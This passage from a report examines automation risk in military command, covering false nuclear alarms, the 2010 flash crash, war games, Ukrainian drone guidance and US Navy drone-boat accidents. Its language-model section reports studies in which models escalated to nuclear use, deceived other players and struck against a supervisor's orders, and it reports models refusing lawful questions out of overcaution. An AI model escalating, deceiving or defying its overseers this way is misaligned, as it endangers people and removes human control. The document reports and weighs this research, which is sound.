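The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory of accidents to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Engineers add backups so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. Sagan, like UNIDIR, objected that backups add complexity and encourage greater risk-taking. He also warned of common-mode failures, and of people taking less care because they expect someone else to catch an error.

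Added complexity can cause false alarms, as it did during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the Air Force turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba to give extra warning. Operators were running a test tape of a missile launch when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they reported a missile heading for Florida. Without the extra radar there would have been no false alarm. Similarly, NORAD added the line check to make communications more reliable, but in 1980 it sent false reports of missiles to three command posts.

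Officials drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. Brown wrote to Carter in 1979 that "the system corrects errors before they cascade". Hart and Goldwater argued that the system as a whole had worked in 1980 because people had recognized the machines' errors. They also denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. GAO's 1985 testimony, however, described American forces as having come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

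The evidence favours the senators' account of how far the alarms escalated. No bomber taxied, no missile attack conference took place, and officers doubted the warnings almost at once. The direct links to satellites and radars were themselves a form of redundancy, and without them officers would have had only NORAD's false display. Sagan's theory is most useful for telling good backups from bad ones. The direct links gave officers independent measurements of the outside world, while the line check only added another way for the computer to send a false message.

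Sagan is more convincing when he argues that past success offers little reassurance. He asked what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The Soviet training launches of March 1980 came 11 weeks before the chip failed. Possible threats appeared about every four days in that period, so a 32-minute false alarm had only about a one in 130 chance of overlapping with another event that lasted ten minutes. An overlap would be more likely in a crisis, when both sides would be moving forces and launching more aircraft, and officers would find a real attack easier to believe.

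The other side might also react. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked in 1980, a US defence official would not rule out that Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing for take-off and raise their own alert.

### Perimeter and the removal of human judgement

The Soviet Union worried that an American attack would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system of command missiles that could fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to other missiles in their silos. People often call Perimeter the "Dead Hand" and describe it as a machine that would start a nuclear war by itself.

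According to Podvig (2025), leaders had to issue a preliminary command before Perimeter could launch. A reserve command post then had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post. Soviet officials discussed having the system launch automatically once these conditions were met, but documents show that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated that way. A few officers in a bunker would still have had to assess the situation.

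Perimeter may even have reduced the danger of a launch on an uncertain warning, because leaders have less reason to launch early if they are confident that retaliation will follow their deaths. A false alarm like Petrov's could not have triggered Perimeter, because there would have been no nuclear explosions. The risk was that leaders would give the preliminary command in a crisis, and the reserve post would then lose contact and mistake other evidence for nuclear explosions.

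Fully automatic launch in response to a missile warning would be much more dangerous. A program could perform some of the checks that worked in 1979 and 1980, perhaps faster than the officers did, such as refusing to launch unless both satellites and radar detected missiles. But its designers would have to foresee every important way the evidence could be wrong. Petrov could doubt a satellite warning that the system rated as reliable, because the attack made no strategic sense. In June 1980, the officers' checklist did not cover their situation, but they could telephone one another. An automatic system would also leave leaders no time to decide that a single missile was an accident and hold back, as Soviet leaders might have done.

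### Rules on AI in nuclear command

Governments have so far concentrated on keeping the final decision with people. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it was not legally binding and included no way to check compliance.

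The following month, the US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision. This statement of policy does not ban AI from warning or planning systems. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and called for human control. The United States and Russia voted against it.

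The armed forces want to use AI for analysis. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI would help people decide faster while they remained in charge. Russia's public doctrine has also made warning data more important. Since 2020 it has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile attack as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, and a 2024 revision added reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig cautions that the wording may be meant to create uncertainty, and that Russia may still prefer to wait for explosions before responding.

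Requiring a human to make the final decision would not have prevented any of the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. People already made that decision, but they lacked reliable information. Podvig (2023) asks what would have happened if the random numbers of June 1980 had been an assessment from a sophisticated AI program. Officers could still have called NORAD, but the call might not have helped if nobody there understood how the program had reached its conclusion. The 2022 American commitment covers this problem in principle because it includes actions that inform the president. The Biden–Xi statement does not cover such actions, so either country could let AI interpret its satellite data without violating it.

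## Escalation between opposing automated systems: war games, language models and the 2010 stock market crash

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 each began inside one country's warning system. Failures can also arise between two countries, when their programs react to each other's moves in a loop that neither country designed or can test by itself. Such a loop can lead to a fight that nobody wanted.

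No war is publicly known to have started through escalation between opposing automated systems. The evidence about this risk comes from the 2010 stock market crash, a war game with imaginary autonomous forces, and experiments in which language models played the leaders of nuclear powers.

### Two programs that answer each other

Suppose that two countries patrol a disputed strait with drones. Each country's software counts the drones in the other's last move and replies with 10 per cent more. Either rule seems reasonable on its own, since a slightly stronger reply shows resolve without looking like an attack. Together they produce steady growth:

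strength after *n* replies = first move × 1.1ⁿ

| Number of replies | Strength (first move = 1) | Time if each reply takes six hours | Time if each reply takes two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1 | 2 days | 16 seconds |
| 25 | 10.8 | 6 days | 50 seconds |
| 49 | 107 | 12 days | 98 seconds |

Officers who take six hours over each reply have days to notice that the confrontation is escalating and telephone the other side. When automated systems reply in two seconds, the confrontation becomes 100 times larger before anyone can finish that call.

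Whether the exchange grows depends on both sides' rules. If one side replies with 20 per cent more and the other with 10 per cent less, each round multiplies the strength by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the exchange still grows. If the second side replies with 20 per cent less, the multiplier is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the confrontation dies down. The first country's engineers can't tell which will happen, because it depends on a number in the enemy's software. Sensor errors can also cause growth. If both sides intend an equal reply but each overestimates the other's last move by 10 per cent, the strength grows exactly as in the table.

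### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-recorded real case is the US stock market crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, investigated the crash jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Their staffs released the final findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces their summary, which covers the worst moments second by second.

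Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that day, and less money was on offer to buy shares and related contracts. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 "E-Mini" contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. In an earlier sale, the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many, using both manual orders and software that took account of price and time. This time the program took no account of price or time and aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute.

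Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts. By 2:41 they had bought about as many as they wanted and began to sell. Over the next few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, many of them with one another, and the fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. For example, if volume doubles from 20,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, a 9 per cent rule raises the program's sales from 1,800 to 3,600, even if the extra volume consists of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

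At 2:45, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell by 1.7 per cent in about the same time, and the outstanding offers to buy dropped to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders can enter, change or cancel orders during such a pause, but the exchange executes none of them. The exchange then sets a new price by auction, as it does every morning. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its earlier level. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery did not depend on stopping the original seller.

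Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of their paper, first written in 2010, that high-frequency traders had worsened the crash but not caused it. The later version adds that these firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Their programs therefore seem to have behaved much as they did on ordinary days, but this time in combination with an unusually large and indiscriminate seller.

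The regulators based part of their account on the first draft of this research, so its support for that account is not fully independent. Nanex, a market data company, disagreed with the regulators, arguing that the fund never placed orders that would sell immediately at the available price. However, two other researchers found that about half of the fund's orders were of that kind.

The five-second pause covered only the E-Mini. In the market for individual shares, many trading firms' own safety limits switched off their programs when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, and some firms withdrew completely. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny, while others sold for $100,000. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

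### What could supply a pause between enemies

Every E-Mini trade passed through one exchange, which could stop all the traders at the same instant. No trader lost by stopping, because no rival could continue. Halts across several markets depend on agreement between exchanges. According to a report by the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), the other exchanges have agreed to stop whenever the New York Stock Exchange stops after a large fall in prices.

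Enemies have no shared exchange that can pause both sides. A country that holds back its drones for five seconds cannot be sure that the other side will do the same, and it may lose the drones. It also cannot undo the worst results afterwards, whereas the stock exchanges cancelled the worst trades that evening. An agreement between states on military incidents could set a common rule, but only if both sides programmed their systems to follow it.

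A country can also limit its own software. In the drone example, suppose one side's program never replies with more than five times the first move unless an officer approves. The other side's program will then never send more than 5.5 times the first move, so a limit on one side is enough to stop the growth. But an enemy who learns of the limit can attack with 50 times the first move and face a reply of only five times the first move until the officer acts. The limit therefore weakens the system in the situation the country bought it for, which makes this failure hard to mitigate.

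The individual shares show that switching off can also be dangerous. Each firm's decision to do so was prudent, but together the firms removed the buyers who might have steadied prices. An air defence system that shuts down whenever its data look strange could similarly leave a gap in the defences during an attack.

The length of a pause matters too. The advisory committee thought the five-second stop had worked well in May 2010, but doubted it would be long enough if alarming news were driving prices down. It recommended that regulators and exchanges consider a second, longer stage. Five seconds was enough for trading computers to send new orders, but officers would need much longer to assess a warning. NORAD took 15 minutes to judge its June 1980 warning false.

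### RAND's war game with automated forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports the results of a war game run by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation. The game was set in a future in which China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all four countries had autonomous forces. The lead researcher, Yuna Wong, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

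In Fukuda's account of the game for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Japan and the United States held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this and did not know what it meant. After the blockade failed, China used submarines and drones to stop Japanese civilian ships from leaving port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent autonomous aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot some of them down.

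Nobody had died yet when Japan and the United States decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed submarine. China responded with a large missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

The first human deaths "really raised the temperature", Wong says, although the researchers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. The players had also changed the machines' degree of autonomy to show resolve.

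Speed matters less in Fukuda's account than in RAND's summary. The Japanese and American side made a deliberate decision that caused the first deaths, after a series of Chinese attacks that probably seemed low-risk because they killed nobody. Misunderstanding and the apparently low risk of attacking uncrewed machines explain this sequence at least as well as the speed of the software.

RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people face the danger. In the war game, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, and China was closer to the riskier one. But China kept the initiative throughout, while its opponents mostly reacted. A navy that adopts the safer arrangement when its enemy does not may therefore give that enemy an advantage.

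This was a single exploratory game, and other players might have chosen differently, so it can show that a path to war is plausible but not how likely it is.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can replay a crisis many times by using language models as the players. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of Llama 2. Each model made decisions for a country, and another model described the consequences. The permitted moves included trade talks, messages, cyberattacks, invasions and nuclear strikes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful moves were more common than aggressive ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

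Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts by giving both a crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the description of the crisis strongly affected their choices.

The models in both studies are now old, but better reasoning has not removed the problem. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem before answering. Fujimoto and Benz report that some models still took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

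Payne's own experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the models led two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides moved simultaneously. Each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. It picked the action from 30 descriptions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from –95 to 1,000 but did not show the models the scores. The game occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew this was an accident.

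In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne classifies as tactical nuclear use. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but none did. Opponents responded to nuclear moves by reducing their level of force only 25 per cent of the time. Some models also tried to take advantage of their own accidents. Claude, for instance, reasoned that an accidental escalation might give it cover for a deliberate one.

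All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and the game's random accidents raised it to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in scenarios without a deadline and lost all four of its games against other models. When there was a deadline, it won six of eight games, and its median peak score rose from 175 to 900. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

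The opponent mattered as well, as these three games in the same scenario show.

| Players in the "Alliance" scenario | Highest level reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 (threat of a strategic nuclear attack) | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 (above the threshold for tactical nuclear use) | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 (nuclear signalling only) | 40 turns |

Each pair played only one game, so some of the difference may be chance. But the pattern resembles the drone example, where neither side's rule alone was enough to predict the outcome. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only against itself, in a scenario without a deadline, would have concluded that it was cautious.

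### How much the design of the games explains

Other researchers changed the design of the war game and got a different result. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which the models could write any move they liked and set their own goals. The two sides avoided war, and avoided it again in a second version where one side had new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

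League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives in a game rather than the models' own tendencies. They ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the objectives were different, and Payne's models chose their moves from a fixed list. They say they do not know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the objectives and the list of moves separately. More runs of a single setup would not answer the question, because they would repeat any bias in that setup.

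Payne's prompts probably contributed to the aggression. In one scenario, Payne told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this instruction as a reason to press its advantage. The briefing also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini may have been following its assigned role when it called its own unpredictability a useful tool.

The 95 per cent figure may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, because Payne counts every action scored at 450 or more as tactical nuclear use, and some of those actions are threats, such as the strategic nuclear threat at 850. Every game also produced a winner, even when it reached all-out nuclear war, which in reality might leave both countries in ruins.

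The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction. A model asked to play the leader of an invented state could choose a dramatic move that it would not recommend to a real officer. It may also repeat a familiar story. In Napoleonic war games run by League and Dawson, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. This objection weakens any forecast of how a model would behave in a real crisis, but it offers little reassurance because it applies equally to models that stay calm in tests.

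These objections are strong reasons not to treat 95 per cent as the chance that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear weapons. They do less to weaken the finding that small changes in a prompt can make a restrained model aggressive, because League and Dawson's own games support that finding.

### Knowing the rules of war

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models know the rules that soldiers must follow. Its 519 multiple-choice questions are based on the US military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. Three language models drafted the questions from the official texts, and people checked them. One question is about an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions.

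Johns and colleagues tested 21 models, many of them small enough to run on equipment in the field. Average accuracy ranged from 81 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which each got about 24 questions wrong. Questions about moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners were among the hardest. A few models refused to answer some questions, apparently because words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered their safety filters. Johns and colleagues count these refusals as failures because an officer who asks about a lawful action needs an answer.

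A high score shows that a model can recognise a rule among three options, but not that it would apply the rule over 20 turns against an opponent. Even perfect compliance might not prevent escalation. Under the rule in another question, force used in self-defence "may exceed the means and intensity of the hostile act", as long as its nature, duration and scope do not go beyond what is required. Two sides could both follow that rule and still respond a little more strongly each time.

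### From launch authority to planning

No armed force is known to let a language model launch weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes to let one make nuclear decisions. The more immediate question is how a model's advice affects the people who decide. US commanders already use a language model within Maven. Fujimoto and Benz describe commercial command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes ways to attack targets, as well as partnerships between arms manufacturers and leading AI companies. The Pentagon's plan for connecting its command networks relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and includes links to nuclear command and control.

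A staff officer who asks for a plan will normally state an objective and often a deadline. Some models turned aggressive in these games under those conditions, so the experiments may be more relevant to planning tools than to machines with launch authority.

People would still approve each step, which would slow the exchange and give them time to notice where it was heading. But they would be less likely to stop it if every option on the screen was stronger than the enemy's last move. A command could require its software to include concessions in every list of options, but the software might not recommend them, since Payne's models never chose one even when they were losing.

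## Autonomous drones and boats: Ukraine's battlefield and US Navy trials

In Ukraine, two armies have spent years changing their drones and jammers in response to each other. Both use machine learning to steer some drones through the last part of the flight, because jamming can cut the pilot's radio link. Automated steering makes a hit more likely, but nobody can call the drone back once the link is lost.

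The software still does only part of the operator's job. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described both sides as using machine learning for narrow tasks such as guidance and target locking. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported that AI still could not fully replace the operator.

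### How jamming moves control onto the drone

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drone is a small first-person-view (FPV) quadcopter, which a pilot flies into the target by watching video from its camera. The pilot's commands and the video both travel by radio, and a jammer drowns them out by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes how Russia uses portable jammers to protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger ones with their own generators to cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukraine's own drones.

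Radio control has other weaknesses. Hills and buildings can block the signal, and the delay can reach two or three seconds. In three seconds a truck driving at 60 km/h moves 50 metres.

Jammers also block satellite navigation. Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border, so some of them navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures. Russia has fitted similar navigation to its Geran attack drones, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). The software can locate the drone by matching the terrain, but this does not show whether the building at the destination has become a school since planners chose it.

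Another way to counter jamming is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. These drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). The pilot keeps control until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

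### Terminal guidance step by step

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through its final approach. CSIS describes how it works in the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. Before the flight, the crew enters a code to activate the targeting function, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use it. The pilot then flies towards the target area by video, with the signal strength shown on the screen. If jamming begins, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone.

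The pilot finds a target, checks it in an enlarged part of the picture, and locks on to it. The software then follows the chosen patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link works. If the link fails, the drone continues to the target without further corrections.

A person has chosen the target in this sequence, so the drone fits the Pentagon's category of a semi-autonomous weapon. Some systems also help choose the target. Software from the Ukrainian company ZIR System recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. It can lock on from one kilometre away and operate alone for up to three kilometres. The company wants to build a version that finds and attacks targets independently, which would be an autonomous weapon.

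Tracking and recognition can fail separately. A tracker might lose a truck behind some trees and pick up another vehicle on the far side, even though the pilot chose the right target. A recognition program might identify the wrong vehicle as the target from the start, and the tracker would then follow that vehicle correctly.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

The best available figures come from CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officials, front-line operators and manufacturers. The table's last column shows the average number of drones needed per success, calculated from the rates.

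| Type of flight | Flights that succeed | Drones per success |
|---|---|---|
| Most FPV flights without guidance | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Flights by highly skilled pilots without guidance | 30–50% | 2–3 |
| Flights with guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

CSIS concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but the gain depends heavily on the pilot. Guidance multiplies the 10 per cent success rate at the bottom of the table's range by seven or eight, and raises the best pilots' rate by 40 to 170 per cent. An unnamed Ukrainian official gave another baseline in 2024, saying that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

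These estimates come from people involved in the war, some of whom sell the equipment. Nobody flew both kinds of drone against the same targets under the same jamming, and units may have saved guided drones for large targets, which are easier to track. A "success" can mean hitting a tank or trench somewhere within a reasonable radius, and a tank may survive if the drone misses its weak points.

The first users may have been unusual as well. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, or about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built. According to an estimate in Breaking Defense (2025), it aimed to make them half of all its drone purchases in 2025. The military blog Trench Art reports that guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and reached medium-range ones in 2026. Rates from early 2025 may not apply to this larger fleet or against newer Russian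 defences.

Still, a large improvement is plausible, because guidance helps where manual control is weakest. A pilot who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away said there was "absolutely no way" to reach it unaided, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*.

### How an adapting enemy causes distribution shift

A change of terrain alone can cause distribution shift. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that was trained to recognize targets in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Fog, snow and darkness can cause similar errors by hiding the features the software relies on. New equipment can also cause errors. A tank with a metal cage welded over it to stop drones, for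 example, no longer has the outline that appears in older photographs.

An enemy, unlike the weather, adapts to defeat the software and keeps the changes that work. Russian and Ukrainian forces both use camouflage and decoys, including inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. CSIS reports that AI can help expose these tricks, but also that they confuse both recognition programs and human operators. Both findings can be true, since a program may do well against the decoys in its training images and badly against new ones.

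Ukrainian engineers respond by training small models on small sets of images so that they can update the models quickly. Speed matters because each version is useful only until the enemy changes again. Suppose the enemy adopts a new disguise every six weeks. If engineers need four weeks to collect images, retrain the model and install it, the software will be out of date for four of every six weeks. Cutting the update time to one week would reduce that to one week in six.

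Hardware takes longer to change. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to meet military requirements dating from the early 2010s, when US forces faced little jamming. The drone's fixed radio frequencies made it easy to jam in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio staff visited the country more than 30 times over the next two years while developing a replacement. Ukraine stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 after its security service found that they crashed and missed their targets, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development.

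Russia also adapts, and its guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) attribute the gain to improvements in satellite navigation. According to CSIS, either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, though encryption makes the software harder to copy.

Engineers can respond by retraining the model often, but this can create other errors. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a model for one setting can make it worse in others, including some that were in its original training data. The problem is more serious if an army moves its soldiers in ordinary vans. Engineers can retrain the model to mark more vans as targets, but it will then also mark more vans that carry civilians. This trade-off makes the failure hard to mitigate under the definition used for the Patriot.

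### Drone boats and aircraft in American tests

Ukraine's naval drones are mostly remote-controlled boats, but the US Navy wants boats that can travel in groups without human command. Three tests of such boats went wrong in 2025, all without enemy involvement.

In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that ran on Anduril's Lattice software. Boats rejected their inputs and idled, becoming a hazard to other vessels, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Crews worked overnight and were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. TechCrunch reported that more than a dozen boats failed. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military.

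On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a Californian harbour when the drone accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. The Navy command in charge said the drone had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. It did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command.

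Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). An operator on the dock had accidentally switched off the safety lock that kept the drone boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode, software from L3Harris required the boat to stay 80 metres from every other object. This rule was meant to prevent collisions, but it helped cause the accident because the boat sped away from the towboat while still tied to it. It remains unclear why the drone boat later turned back towards the captain in the water.

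In July a software fault left another drone boat motionless during a test. While officials were trying to fix it, a second drone boat hit its side at speed and jumped over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) described the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

| Mishap in 2025 | Part played by software or equipment | Part played by people |
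|---|---|---|
| May: boats idle at sea | Boats rejected their inputs | Sailors said company staff had misguided the military |
| June: towboat capsizes | The distance rule operated during towing; the captain had no way to take control | An operator switched off the safety lock by mistake |
| July: collision | One boat stalled and the other did not avoid it | Human error contributed, but its nature is not public |

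A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both involved software failures and human error. Communication had also broken down between the boats' systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The company defended its product and said the operator in the June accident was not its employee.

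The known repairs after the June accident were simple. Engineers added a physical button that blocks accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. Neither change makes a boat less useful in war. Making idling safe is harder, because a stationary boat can still be in another vessel's way, whereas a driverless car can often stop at the roadside.

The Navy moved on to armed use within about a year. In July 2026 it held its first live-fire exercise with the GARC, the type of boat in the June accident (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). The same month, US forces attacked a naval maintenance site in Iran with three Corsairs, made by one of the companies whose boats had collided. This was the first time American sea drones had struck a target in combat, according to *Sea drones strike Iranian port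 in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026).

The US Air Force also lost an autonomous aircraft on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed fighter, crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt. The manufacturer, General Atomics, reported in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new design. By 21 May engineers had corrected the software and YFQ-42A flights had resumed. Like the Patriot's clock error, this was a miscalculation that engineers could find and correct without weakening the system.

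### Weapons that nobody can recall

The towboat captain could not take control of the drone boat, but the Navy could give future captains a stop button. CSIS writes that operators can override a drone's autonomous functions, but a Ukrainian pilot whose link has failed cannot do so.

The period without control depends on how far away the drone is when the link fails. The table is based on the assumptions that the drone flies at 90 km/h and that the link fails immediately after the pilot locks on.

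| Distance to the target at lock-on | Time without control |
|---|---|
| 300 metres | 12 seconds |
| 1 kilometre | 40 seconds |
| 2 kilometres | 80 seconds |
| 3 kilometres | 2 minutes |

An ambulance can pull up beside a damaged truck in 40 seconds, or the truck's crew can climb out and surrender. Locking on from farther away also gives the pilot less visual detail to judge by. Without zoom, a vehicle at one kilometre fills about one eleventh as much of the picture as it does at 300 metres.

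If designers programmed the drone to abandon its attack whenever it lost contact, Russia could defeat it with an ordinary jammer, which is the problem terminal guidance was meant to solve. A less drastic rule would have pilots lock on as late as the jamming allows, so that they choose the target from a closer view. Against a portable jammer with a radius of 300 metres, a pilot could wait until the drone was just outside that radius, and would then be without control for only the last 12 seconds. This would not help against jammers that cover a wide area. Fibre-optic drones avoid this trade-off, but only within the cable's reach.

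### The missing evidence on misidentification

CSIS reports that a unit using drones with onboard guidance may need one or two per target instead of eight or nine, which matters because operators work under threat of detection and counterattack. New operators can learn to use the guidance in a day or less. Fewer misses may also protect civilians, since some missed drones could hit houses, though many would land in empty fields. At a success rate of 12 per cent, there are about 730 misses for every 100 hits, compared with about 33 at 75 per cent.

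The published rates don't show how often drones hit the wrong target. If a pilot mistakes a farmer's van for an army vehicle, destroying it still counts as a hit. Guidance could make such mistakes more common if it stops pilots from correcting them at the last moment. Suppose pilots choose the wrong object five times in 100. If they can steer until impact, and turn away from half of these objects as the picture gets clearer, between two and three of every 100 hits will be on the wrong object. If the link fails after lock-on, they can't turn away, and the figure will be five.

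People also misidentify targets without software. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have caught the contradictions, but opposes letting it make the decision in close combat, where a figure at a window may be holding a rifle or hanging out washing. Ramos is more willing to accept autonomous weapons in the open sky or at sea. However, Patriot and Aegis crews shot down friendly jets and an airliner in places with far fewer objects than a city street, which is a reason for caution there too.

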